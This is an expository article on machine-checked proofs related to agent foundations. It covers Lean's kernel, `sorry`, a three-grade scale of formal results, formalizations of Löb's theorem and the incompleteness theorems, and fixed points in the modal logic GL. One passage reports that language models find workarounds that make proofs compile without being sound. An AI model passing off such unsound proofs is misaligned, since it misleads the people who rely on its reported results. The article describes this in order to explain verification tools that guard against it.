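# Machine-checked proofs in agent foundations: what has been verified, what is missing, and how near automated provers are

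## What does it mean for a theorem about agents to be machine-checked?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents: how they reason about themselves, choose, learn and cooperate. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that took up the subject in the 2010s as groundwork for safe artificial intelligence, but a good part of the mathematics is older and comes from logic, decision theory and game theory. Three examples of its theorems:

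- An agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
- Two programs, each written to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that the other one cooperates, do both cooperate.
- There is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, and revises them day by day, such that no trader running in polynomial time can win unlimited money against it while risking only a limited sum.

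All three theorems have proofs on paper, but readers of paper proofs miss mistakes. The second theorem rests on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Arguments of this kind go wrong easily because one has to distinguish "the theory proves this sentence" from "the theory proves that it proves this sentence" at every line. A computer can keep track of that distinction. A theorem is machine-checked when a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, has accepted a complete proof of it.

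People also call this "formalizing" a theorem, which means writing code in a proof assistant and running a checker. But they also use the word for finding a precise mathematical definition of a notion, such as trust, on paper. To avoid confusion, Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, keep "formalize" for the logician's technique and use "mechanize" for the computer work. From here on, "formalize" has the computer sense, except in the name "formalized Löb's theorem", which refers to the version of Löb's theorem that a theory proves about itself, with or without a computer.

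### From definition to kernel

To prove a theorem about lotteries in a proof assistant, someone must first define a lottery in the formal language, then state the theorem, and then prove it. In Lean, the proof assistant that most recent work uses, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the claimed type. Most people build the term with tactics, which are short commands that run small programs, instead of writing it by hand.

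The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of the system that must be correct for its results to be trusted. Freer and Subramanian (2026) report in *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, that Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. They compare the term to a cryptographic certificate, in that a prover may find it by any method, however unreliable, because a small independent checker will examine it afterwards. Bugs in tactics and hallucinations by a language model do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad terms.

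Kernels can have bugs too, which is why programmers have written several independently. *Test "mathlib"*, from Lean Kernel Arena's public comparison of such kernels, uses a 112-million-line low-level export of Lean's entire main library. Several kernels accept the whole file, one in 63 seconds.

A theorem about natural numbers takes two lines:

```lean
theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
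  rfl
```

The first line gives the name, the variable and the statement. The second gives the proof. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, succeeds when both sides compute to the same thing. They do here because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second argument, and `n + 0 = n` is the first clause of the definition. (`0 + n = n` is not part of the definition and needs a proof by induction. This surprises most beginners, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain it at some length.) The kernel checks that the term `rfl` produces is a proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n.

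Here is the same theorem without a proof:

```lean
theorem plus_zero' (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles this as well, with a warning. The keyword `sorry` marks a step that the writer has not proved. Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can be used to prove anything, according to the Lean documentation. The kernel has therefore checked only that the statement is well-formed and follows from this axiom. Changed to `n + 0 = n + 1`, the statement still compiles with `sorry` but fails with `rfl`.

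The `sorry` in the second snippet is easy to see, but one in a lemma that another lemma depends on, perhaps in another file, is easy to miss. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean's editor still puts blue check marks next to the final theorem in that case. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through its dependencies. If `sorryAx` is in the list, the proof has a gap somewhere. A clean result shows at most three axioms, all standard in Lean and routinely used in ordinary mathematics: that logically equivalent propositions are equal, that related elements become equal in a quotient, and the axiom of choice.

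That is enough for honest work, but The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. Freer and Subramanian explain that a language model, even without trying to deceive anyone, will find workarounds that make the code compile, whether or not the proof is sound. The strictest check uses a tool named comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the official kernel, an independent one, or both, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. No kernel can check whether that statement says what its writer meant.

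### Three grades of formal result

"Formalized in Lean" can describe very different amounts of work, so it helps to sort formal results into three grades.

Grade 1 is a formal statement without a proof, like the snippet with `sorry`. It is useful because writing it requires settling every definition, and it gives a human or machine prover an exact target. Collections of such statements exist, including the Formal Conjectures repository, which Rothgang (2026) lists in *Introduction to Mathlib* among the projects built on Lean's main library.

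Grade 2 is a complete proof from an assumed interface. It assumes that an object with certain properties exists, but nobody has yet built one. Grade 3 is a proof about a concrete system, with nothing assumed beyond the theorem's own conditions and the proof assistant's standard axioms.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows the difference well, because Saitou and Noguchi proved it at both grades. The theorem is that no consistent theory T with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. To state it one needs a provability predicate, an arithmetical formula which expresses, of the code number of a sentence, that T proves the sentence. Write □σ for "T proves σ". The grade 2 version supposes that such a predicate exists and has three properties, the derivability conditions (in slightly simplified form):

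- D1: if T proves σ, then T proves □σ.
- D2: T proves □(σ → π) → (□σ → □π).
- D3: T proves □σ → □□σ.

It also supposes that T allows diagonalization, which provides a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the choice of G, so T would be inconsistent. Hence a consistent T does not prove G. The derivability conditions make it possible to formalize this argument in T. From □G, T derives □□G by D3 and □¬□G by D1 and D2, and so □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. T therefore proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and so ¬□⊥ → G. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency. If T proved it, T would also prove G, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

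This argument doesn't depend on how □ is defined, which makes it easy to formalize but leaves open whether anything satisfies the conditions. To get from grade 2 to grade 3, Saitou and Noguchi had to show that something does, and this step took most of the work. They coded terms, formulas and proofs as numbers, wrote the formula for "x is the code of a provable sentence", and proved D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma for a weak arithmetic called IΣ₁, in which induction is available only for formulas of a simple form. Doing this purely by manipulating formal derivations would have meant working in "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system", which they thought hardly practical, so they reasoned about models of the arithmetic instead. They then applied the abstract theorem to this concrete predicate and obtained the second incompleteness theorem for arithmetic.

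`#print axioms` does not always distinguish the two grades. A Lean user can assume an interface by declaring its properties as axioms, which then appear in the list. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* recommends this as a way to explore an idea before spending the time to construct a model. The user can also make the interface a hypothesis of the theorem, as Saitou and Noguchi do. The interface then does not appear in the list, because the theorem has been proved as a conditional. A project's own statistics have the same limit. The appendix to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on an AI-assisted formalization of a result in quantum complexity theory, reports zero `sorry` and zero custom axioms in 126,367 lines of Lean. That is a strong result, and it rules out any interface assumed as an axiom, but someone still has to read the statement of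 the main theorem to rule out an interface assumed as a hypothesis.

A particular danger of grade 2 is that the interface may be impossible to satisfy, even when its assumptions look modest. Suppose someone assumed a consistent theory with a provability predicate meeting D1 to D3, allowed diagonalization, and added that the theory proves □σ → σ (if σ is provable, then σ) for every σ. When σ is ⊥, the theory would prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which the argument above rules out. Since no such theory exists, every theorem about it would be vacuously true, and the kernel would accept them all.

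A grade 2 theorem is more general, though, because it holds for every predicate that meets the conditions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A good grade 3 proof is often a grade 2 proof plus one construction.

A result is grade 2 if its formal proof relies on an assumption that the informal theorem does not make. Hypotheses that are already part of the informal theorem do not lower the grade. For example, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about agents that satisfy four axioms, so a formal proof can take those axioms as hypotheses and still count as grade 3 if it defines lotteries outright.

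Unfinished projects can be hard to grade. Freer and Subramanian describe one about the Noperthedron, a convex polyhedron in which no hole can be cut large enough for a copy of itself to pass through. As of March 2026, the continuous mathematics was complete and a single `sorry` remained, standing for a computer search over about 18.7 million regions. Strictly, the final theorem was still grade 1. The same work would have been grade 2 if the team had stated the outcome of the search as an explicit hypothesis.

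### Why the library sets the price

A formal proof can cite theorems that are already in a library, but it must include proofs of any others it uses. *Introduction to Lean* derives a small corollary of Euclid's theorem on primes in two lines, because the infinitude of primes is already in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean 4. The formalization of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences, from probability theory, took over 43,000 lines in more than a hundred files, and Freer and Subramanian report that most of the effort went into measure theory that Mathlib lacked. They warn that a missing dependency can take more work than the target theorem and may have missing dependencies of its own. An older project, the formalization of the odd order theorem in group theory, took six years. The table of project sizes in *FormaTheoria* (2026) lists it at about 150,000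 lines with its libraries, of which about 40,000 are for the theorem itself.

Rothgang, who works for the Mathlib Initiative, gave Mathlib's size in August 2026 as 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives the same figures for September. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) instead counted the lines in the source files that begin a theorem or lemma, and got roughly 182,000 as of 7 October 2026. The gap between the two theorem counts is probably due mostly to entries that Lean generates automatically, which Rothgang's slides mention.

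A large library can still cover some fields thinly. Of those 182,000 theorems and lemmas, Fountoulakis and colleagues found 13 on the error and stability of numerical methods, a large and old branch of applied mathematics. Agent foundations draws on several branches of mathematics, so some of its theorems would take much more work to formalize than others. Results about provability need proofs coded inside arithmetic, which Saitou and Noguchi built in their own library on top of Mathlib. The theorem about polynomial-time traders needs a theory of running time, and Lean lags behind other proof assistants in complexity theory, according to Freer and Subramanian.

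AI systems are reducing the human work needed to fill gaps in the library. Anthropic's Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with little human guidance. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43 million lines produced in 24 days, which Fountoulakis and colleagues note was built on earlier formalizations. Building a missing library therefore no longer has to take years of human work, at least for a company with that much computing power. Someone still has to produce the missing mathematics and, for definitions in particular, someone has to check that it is the right mathematics.

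### The proof assistants

Lean is only one of the systems in which logicians and computer scientists have checked results that bear on agents.

- Lean has dependent types, which means that a type can mention a value (the type of lists of length n, for instance), and a single large library in ordinary classical logic.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, has dependent types too, but its logic is constructive unless the user adds classical axioms, and its results lie scattered over hundreds of separate packages.
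- Agda is another constructive system with dependent types, in which users mostly write the proof term themselves, as a program, instead of calling tactics.
- Isabelle, in its usual form Isabelle/HOL, works in higher-order logic with simpler types and has strong built-in automation, along with an archive of more than a thousand formal developments.
- HOL Light and HOL4 use much the same logic as Isabelle/HOL, and HOL Light has an exceptionally small kernel.

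A theorem checked in any of these proof assistants is machine-checked, and the three grades apply to all of them. But a proof written for one does not run in another, and two grade 3 proofs can be built on different concrete theories. Lawrence Paulson had already proved the second incompleteness theorem in Isabelle, for a theory of hereditarily finite sets (finite sets whose members are finite sets, and so on down). Saitou and Noguchi wanted the theorem for arithmetic in Lean, so they built the coding of proofs there themselves.

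## How has Löb's theorem been machine-checked?

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. Gödel's sentence G, by contrast, is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Peano arithmetic (PA, the usual axioms for the natural numbers) neither proves nor refutes it. A year later Georg Kreisel replied that the answer depends on the provability predicate, and constructed one for which such a sentence is provable and another for which it is not. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that Henkin's sentence is provable for the predicate Gödel had used (Bailitis, 2024, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*).

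Löb proved more than Henkin had asked. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, □ its provability predicate, and σ any sentence.

- Löb's theorem: if T proves □σ → σ, then T proves σ.
- Formalized Löb's theorem: T proves □(□σ → σ) → □σ.

Henkin's sentence is a special case, since T proves □σ → σ whenever it proves that σ and □σ are equivalent.

By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence □σ → σ, which expresses that σ holds if T proves it, only when T proves σ. This is surprising because one would expect a sound theory to prove □σ → σ for every σ. If σ is a contradiction ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ expresses that T is consistent, so the theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that T proves its own consistency only if it also proves ⊥.

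### The derivation

The proof uses the three derivability conditions: D1 (if T proves σ, then T proves □σ), D2 (T proves □(σ → π) → (□σ → □π)) and D3 (T proves □σ → □□σ). It also uses the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then σ". Suppose that T proves □σ → σ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → σ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → σ)), from line 1 by D1.
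3. □ψ → □(□ψ → σ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □σ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → □σ, from line 4, since □ψ implies □□ψ by D3.
6. □ψ → σ, from line 5 and the assumption □σ → σ.
7. ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ψ, from line 7 by D1.
9. σ, from lines 6 and 8.

The formalized version needs a few more steps. Lines 1 to 5 do not use the assumption, so T proves them for any σ. From line 5, T proves (□σ → σ) → (□ψ → σ), and hence (□σ → σ) → ψ by line 1. Applying D1 and D2 gives □(□σ → σ) → □ψ, and combining this with line 5 gives □(□σ → σ) → □σ.

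A proof assistant needs very little to check this. Here is the derivation in Lean without any library, with `p` for σ, `q` for ψ and `T a` for "T proves a":

```lean
theorem loeb {S : Type} (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S) (T : S → Prop)
    (mp : ∀ {a b}, T (imp a b) → T a → T b)
    (k : ∀ a b, T (imp a (imp b a)))
    (s : ∀ a b c, T (imp (imp a (imp b c)) (imp (imp a b) (imp a c))))
    (D1 : ∀ {a}, T a → T (box a))
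    (D2 : ∀ a b, T (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    (D3 : ∀ a, T (imp (box a) (box (box a))))
    {p q : S}
    (diag₁ : T (imp q (imp (box q) p)))
    (diag₂ : T (imp (imp (box q) p) q))
    (h : T (imp (box p) p)) : T p :=
  have chain : ∀ {a b c}, T (imp a b) → T (imp b c) → T (imp a c) :=
    fun ab bc => mp (mp (s _ _ _) (mp (k _ _) bc)) ab
  have l3 : T (imp (box q) (box (imp (box q) p))) := mp (D2 _ _) (D1 diag₁)
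  have l4 : T (imp (box q) (imp (box (box q)) (box p))) := chain l3 (D2 _ _)
  have l5 : T (imp (box q) (box p)) := mp (mp (s _ _ _) l4) (D3 q)
  have l6 : T (imp (box q) p) := chain l5 h
  have l7 : T q := mp diag₂ l6
  mp l6 (D1 l7)
```

The hypotheses `mp`, `k` and `s` are modus ponens and two axioms of propositional logic, and `l3` to `l7` are lines 3 to 7 above. The proof uses no Lean axioms, not even the three standard ones, because everything it needs is a hypothesis. It is an extreme case of a grade 2 proof. It doesn't mention numbers, and `S` need not even be a type of sentences.

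### Why the right predicate is hard to build

Some predicates satisfy D1 to D3 trivially. Bailitis gives the example of a formula true of every number, which makes every sentence count as provable. Getting from grade 2 to a useful grade 3 requires a predicate that picks out only the sentences T proves.

That still isn't enough. If the formula Prf(w, x) expresses that w is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x, we can follow an idea of the logician Andrzej Mostowski and add the clause "and x is not the code of ⊥". If T is consistent, no number codes a proof of ⊥, so the new formula is true of exactly the same pairs of numbers as the old one. But T now proves its own "consistency", because the added clause rules out any proof of ⊥ in the new sense. The second incompleteness theorem therefore fails for the new predicate, and so does Löb's theorem. The new predicate violates condition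 D2, because one can no longer infer from proofs of σ → ⊥ and σ that ⊥ has a proof in the new sense.

Bailitis checked this example in Rocq. Saitou and Noguchi checked a similar one in Lean for Rosser's predicate, under which a sentence counts as provable only if some number codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. T also proves the consistency statement built from this predicate.

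So D2 and D3 depend on what T can prove about the predicate, and knowing which numbers satisfy it does not help. This rules out a shortcut that works well for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (that a consistent theory of this kind leaves some sentence undecided). The shortcut is to assume Church's thesis, the axiom that every function from numbers to numbers is computable, which Rocq's constructive logic allows. The form used here gives every such function a defining formula in arithmetic, so nobody has to write the formula for provability by hand. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) report in their slides, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, that proofs in this style can be up to 90% shorter.

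Their shortcut fails for Löb's theorem because the axiom guarantees too little about the formulas it provides. For the successor function, it provides a formula φ(x, y) for which arithmetic proves φ(0, 1), φ(1, 2), φ(2, 3) and so on, one number at a time, but perhaps not the general law that φ(x, x + 1) holds for all x. D2 needs general laws because it is a claim about an arbitrary x that codes a proof of σ → π and an arbitrary y that codes a proof of σ, and inside T these can't be treated as particular numbers.

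O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, ran into the same obstacle after proving the first incompleteness theorem in Coq. He explains that if he had proved it inside PA, he could have mechanically transformed the proof into a proof in PA that PA proves the first theorem, and the second incompleteness theorem would have followed. A proof in Coq about PA does not allow this step.

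### Arithmetization

The remedy, called arithmetization, is to define formulas and proofs as numbers inside arithmetic and prove their properties there. No way of coding formulas as numbers is canonical, so each project chooses one and then proves many combinatorial facts about it.

The language of arithmetic has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication, equality and order, but none for powers. Formalized Formal Logic, the Lean project that includes Saitou and Noguchi's work, therefore starts by defining the relation y = 2ˣ. A formula with only bounded quantifiers ("for all z below t") can define it, and a theory with induction for such formulas proves that 2⁰ = 1 and that each further power is twice the one before. The proof that 2ˣ exists for every x uses the stronger theory IΣ₁, which has induction for Σ₁ formulas. These formulas assert that some number satisfies a formula with only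 bounded quantifiers.

Powers of 2 let one define the binary digits of a number, and those digits can code a finite set. In Ackermann's coding, x is a member of y if the digit of y at position x is 1 (counting from 0 on the right). The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so it codes the set {0, 2, 3}. Each member also codes a set, with 0 coding the empty set, 2 coding {1} and 3 coding {0, 1}. This gives arithmetic a small set theory in which one can define ordered pairs, functions and finite sequences, and use them to define terms, formulas and proofs. The provability predicate is the formula "there is a number d that codes a proof of the sentence with code x".

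The derivability conditions for this predicate are not equally hard to prove. D1 holds because any proof of σ in T has a particular code, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of σ. D2 requires a general argument inside T that combining any proof of σ → π with any proof of σ gives a proof of π.

D3 takes the most work. It follows from provable Σ₁-completeness. A Σ₁ sentence asserts that some number passes a mechanical check, so if the sentence is true, it can be proved in T by carrying out the check on such a number. Provable Σ₁-completeness is the version of this result formalized in T, meaning that T proves σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. Showing this requires proving inside T that, for arbitrary numbers, every step of such a check can be turned into a piece of formal proof. D3 then follows because □σ asserts that some number codes a proof, which makes it a Σ₁ sentence,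 so T proves □σ → □□σ.

That leaves the diagonal lemma, by which every formula θ(x) has a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ θ(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. Let δ(x) be the formula "θ holds of the code of the sentence obtained by putting the number x into the formula with code x", and let ψ be the sentence obtained by putting δ's own code into δ. By definition, ψ is equivalent to the statement that θ holds of the code of the sentence obtained by putting ⌜δ⌝ into δ. That sentence is ψ itself, so ψ is equivalent to θ(⌜ψ⌝). Proving this equivalence in T requires a formula for substitution and a proof that T computes its value correctly. For Löb's theorem, θ(x) is "if the sentence with code x is provable, then σ".

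### The record from 1986 to 2024

Natarajan Shankar began the machine-checked work on incompleteness in 1986 by verifying the first theorem. O'Connor verified it in 2005 and John Harrison in 2009. The first theorem needs only a predicate that picks out the right sentences, so none of the three had to prove D2 and D3. O'Connor described his work as a basis for the second theorem, which would require proving the derivability conditions. According to Saitou and Noguchi, his implementation takes several facts needed for the second theorem as axioms. They presumably mean a later extension of the code, since the 2005 paper claims only the first theorem. On the three-grade scale, the second theorem is still grade 2 in O'Connor's implementation.

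Lawrence Paulson's Isabelle proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 2014 and 2015, was the first complete machine-checked proof of it. His theory is about hereditarily finite sets instead of numbers, so he did not need to extract sets from binary digits. Bailitis and colleagues still call the definition of the provability predicate and the proofs about it "very arduous". The result is grade 3, but it applies to a set theory instead of arithmetic.

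Popescu and Traytel (2021), also working in Isabelle, asked which properties of a logic each version of the incompleteness theorems needs. Their abstract theorems hold for any logic with the listed properties, and the two relate these theorems to Paulson's results as a concrete case. This approach is useful when a theorem has several variants. For example, one can express consistency as "⊥ is not provable" or, following Robert Jeroslow, as "no sentence is both provable and refutable", and the second incompleteness theorem needs different assumptions for each. Popescu and Traytel proved Jeroslow's version only abstractly, and Saitou and Noguchi later proved it for a concrete predicate.

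None of these works included Löb's theorem itself. A 2016 proof in Agda by Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein did, but for a type theory instead of a theory of numbers or sets. Bailitis, who knew of no other machine-checked proof of the theorem, added two in August 2024:

- In Isabelle, Bailitis started from Paulson's predicate, for which D1 to D3 were already available, and ran the derivation above. This is a grade 3 proof for hereditarily finite sets.
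- In Rocq, Bailitis checked the same derivation for any predicate that satisfies D1 to D3, and then tried to build one. To make this easier he extended PA with function symbols for lists (append, length, element number i and so on) and with axioms for them. He proved D1 and D2 for his predicate and left D3 as future work, so the Rocq proof is grade 2.

The two results show that the hard part is developing the provability predicate. The derivation was easy in both systems, but only Isabelle already had a predicate to use. The Rocq attempt stopped at D3 even though it had built-in list functions, which plain arithmetic lacks.

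### Löb's theorem inside arithmetic

Saitou and Noguchi used Lean to complete the construction for arithmetic. They proved Löb's theorem for every theory T in the language of arithmetic that extends IΣ₁ and has a Δ₁-definable set of axioms, which roughly means that a formula of arithmetic can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom. For any such T, if T proves □σ → σ, then T proves σ. The formalized version is a little stronger than the one at the start of this section, because the weak theory IΣ₁ already proves □(□σ → σ) → □σ, even when □ stands for provability in a much stronger T.

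They also proved that IΣ₁ and PA both meet these conditions and are consistent, so nobody need worry that the theorem is about nothing. (A proof in Lean that PA is consistent does not contradict Gödel, since Lean's logic is far stronger than PA.)

Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, which the project had already checked, states that a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all the theory's models. Saitou and Noguchi could therefore reason about models of IΣ₁ instead of writing derivations in it. A model of IΣ₁ is any structure with addition, multiplication and order that satisfies the axioms. The natural numbers are one model, and others have elements larger than every ordinary number. Saitou and Noguchi fix an arbitrary model V and prove facts about its elements in ordinary Lean, where they can use Mathlib's algebra.

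The documentation of Formalized Formal Logic illustrates the method with exponentiation:

1. Define the relation y = 2ˣ on the elements of an arbitrary model.
2. Write down an arithmetical formula, and prove that it defines this relation in every model.
3. Prove by ordinary mathematics that in every model of IΣ₁ each x has such a y.
4. Conclude by the completeness theorem that IΣ₁ proves "for every x there is a y with y = 2ˣ".

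Step 3 takes extra work because V satisfies induction only for formulas of low complexity. Before each use of induction, one has to show that the property has a definition of low enough complexity. On paper, logicians mostly do this by inspection. In Lean, these checks could have made the project unmanageable, but Aesop, an automatic proof search tool, proves most of them from how the properties are defined.

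The completeness theorem guarantees that a derivation exists without producing one, so the Lean proof doesn't show how long the derivation is. The length matters for an agent that searches only through proofs up to some length. Saitou and Noguchi acknowledge that the syntactic construction would still be worth carrying out, because it is constructive and works over much weaker theories than IΣ₁.

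Their other labour-saving device is a reusable scheme for recursive definitions. Terms, formulas and proofs all have them. A formula, for example, is an atomic formula, or a conjunction of two formulas, or a quantifier followed by a formula, and so on. Instead of constructing each kind of object separately, they proved one general theorem, a version of the Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem for models of IΣ₁. Its input is a rule Φ that takes a collection C of numbers and returns the numbers that can be built from C in one step. For formulas, Φ(C) contains the codes of atomic formulas, the codes of conjunctions of two members of C, and so on. The rule has to satisfy three conditions:

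- When C is a finite set with a code, membership in Φ(C) is Δ₁-definable.
- Enlarging C never removes anything from Φ(C).
- Each member of Φ(C) depends only on the members of C below some bound.

The theorem then provides a definable collection that Φ maps to itself, which in the example is the collection of all codes of formulas. If every x depends only on members of C smaller than x, the collection also has a Δ₁ definition and a principle of structural induction. To prove a Σ₁ property of all formulas by this induction, it is enough to show that each step in building a formula preserves the property. The stronger condition holds for terms, formulas and proofs because the code of each is larger than the codes of its parts.

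The Lean code splits the scheme into a `Blueprint` and a `Construction`. A `Blueprint` contains the defining formula, which is the same for all models. A `Construction` contains the rule Φ in a particular model, with proofs that the formula defines it and that enlarging C removes nothing. The two are separate because some statements need an explicit formula. For instance, the sentence that expresses T's consistency has to be the same in every model. The scheme would probably also work for coding other recursive objects in arithmetic, such as programs.

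Given the predicate and the diagonal lemma, Löb's theorem follows immediately from its abstract version. According to the repository, the proofs of both incompleteness theorems were complete, with no remaining `sorry`, on 4 September 2024, about two weeks after Bailitis submitted his thesis. Solovay's theorem, which connects arithmetic with the modal logic GL, followed on 6 April 2025. Saitou and Noguchi say that none of the code up to that point came from an AI system.

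Saitou and Noguchi write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously reported a full machine-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. The claim is limited to arithmetic, since Paulson's proof of the second theorem is about ten years older. It is consistent with a June 2025 paper by Bailitis and colleagues, who listed Paulson's as the only machine-checked proof of the second theorem but overlooked the Lean proof, which was then nine months old.

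### What is still missing

The Lean result has a small gap for theories whose axioms a program can list but not necessarily recognize. Craig's trick converts any such theory T into an equivalent theory T′ whose axioms a program can recognize. The Lean theorem is that T does not prove the consistency of T′. To replace T′ with T in that statement, Saitou and Noguchi would have to carry out Craig's trick inside arithmetic, which they have not done.

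A larger gap is the lack of partial truth definitions, which are formulas that define truth for arithmetical sentences up to a given complexity. By Tarski's theorem, which the Lean project has also checked, no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. Partial truth definitions are a basic tool for studying reflection principles, which are collections of sentences of the form □σ → σ for all σ in some class. By Löb's theorem, T proves such a sentence only if it proves σ, so adding a reflection principle usually makes T stronger, and logicians want to know by how much. One result is that no consistent extension of T by a listable set of sentences of a certain complexity proves the reflection principle for the matching class. Saitou and Noguchi have not formalized this result because its proof needs partial truth definitions, and another theorem in their library that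 depends on this result still contains a `sorry`. They say that another standard fact, that no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA, is also out of reach for now.

Finally, the concrete theorems hold only for theories in the language of arithmetic. Most mathematicians would choose ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their foundation, and an idealised agent might well reason in it too. Formalizing ZFC in Lean would not by itself yield Löb's theorem for it, because the coding and the provability predicate are tied to the language of arithmetic. One way to transfer the results is through interpretability, where a theory T is interpretable in a theory U if a suitable translation turns every theorem of T into a theorem of U. Set theory interprets PA, since the natural numbers can be defined as sets. Saitou and Noguchi expect that formalizing this interpretation would give the incompleteness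 theorems for set theory without a second round of arithmetization. As far as they know, nobody has formalized interpretability in any proof assistant. For now, their library has only a grade 2 proof of Löb's theorem for ZFC. The abstract version applies to any predicate for ZFC that satisfies D1 to D3, but the library doesn't contain such a predicate.

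## How have modal fixed points been machine-checked?

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to their own provability, and their meaning is often hard to see from their definitions. Gödel's sentence G, for example, is equivalent to T's consistency statement ¬□⊥, which doesn't refer to itself. In the 1970s logicians proved that whenever a sentence refers to itself only inside "it is provable that", one can calculate an equivalent sentence without self-reference. Agent foundations needs this result because two programs that each act on what they can prove about the other have circular definitions of this kind.

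### The logic GL

The calculation takes place in Gödel-Löb logic, or GL. Its formulas consist of variables p, q and so on, the usual connectives, and □. A variable stands for an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic and □ for provability. GL has all propositional tautologies as axioms, and two more for every choice of A and B:

- K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules, modus ponens and necessitation (from A, infer □A). Necessitation and K correspond to the derivability conditions D1 and D2, and Löb's axiom is the formalized Löb's theorem. D3 corresponds to □A → □□A, which GL can derive as follows. Let B be A ∧ □A. Then A implies □B → B, so □A implies □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom this implies □B, and hence □□A. Saitou and Noguchi considered it too tedious to derive □A → □□A in their formal system, so they added it as an axiom, which doesn't change what GL proves.

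A second way to find out what GL proves is to look at models. A model has a finite set of worlds and a relation "x sees y" between them. The relation is transitive (if x sees y and y sees z, then x sees z) and irreflexive (no world sees itself). Each variable is either true or false at each world, and □A is true at x if A is true at every world that x sees. At a world that sees nothing, □A is therefore true for every A, even ⊥.

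Löb's axiom is true at every world in such a model. Suppose □(□A → A) were true at a world x and □A were false there. Then x would see at least one world where A is false. Since the model is finite and has no loops, one of these worlds, y, would see no other world where A is false, so □A would be true at y. But □A → A is also true at y, because x sees y, so A would be true at y, which is a contradiction.

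A formula is provable in GL exactly when it is true at every world of every such model. Krister Segerberg proved this completeness theorem on paper in 1971. Maggesi and Perini Brogi checked it in HOL Light, apparently for the first time, in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021). The usual proof for modal logics takes all maximal consistent sets of formulas as worlds. This fails for GL because some infinite sets of formulas have no model even though each of their finite subsets has one. Following a textbook by George Boolos, Maggesi and Perini Brogi instead built worlds using only subformulas of the formula in question and their negations, which keeps the model finite. They also had to derive about 120 small lemmas inside GL, mostly of the kind that textbooks leave to the reader.

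### Three fixed points

Let A(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside the scope of a box. By the fixed point theorem, there is a formula D, containing only variables of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D). D is unique in the sense that if GL also proves E ↔ A(E), then GL proves D ↔ E.

The theorem fails without the condition on p. If A(p) is ¬p, there is no fixed point, since no formula is equivalent to its own negation. If A(p) is p, every formula is a fixed point.

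Here are three examples that satisfy the condition.

- **p ↔ ¬□p** has the fixed point ¬□⊥. We have to check that GL proves ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, or equivalently □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. From left to right this holds because ⊥ implies everything. From right to left, note that ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so the claim is Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A. This is Gödel's sentence.
- **p ↔ □p** has the fixed point ⊤, the formula that is always true. GL proves ⊤, so it proves □⊤ by necessitation, and ⊤ ↔ □⊤ follows. This is Henkin's sentence, so uniqueness gives another proof that it is provable.
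- **p ↔ □(p → q)** has the fixed point □q. We have to check □q ↔ □(□q → q). The left side implies the right because q implies □q → q, and the other direction is Löb's axiom.

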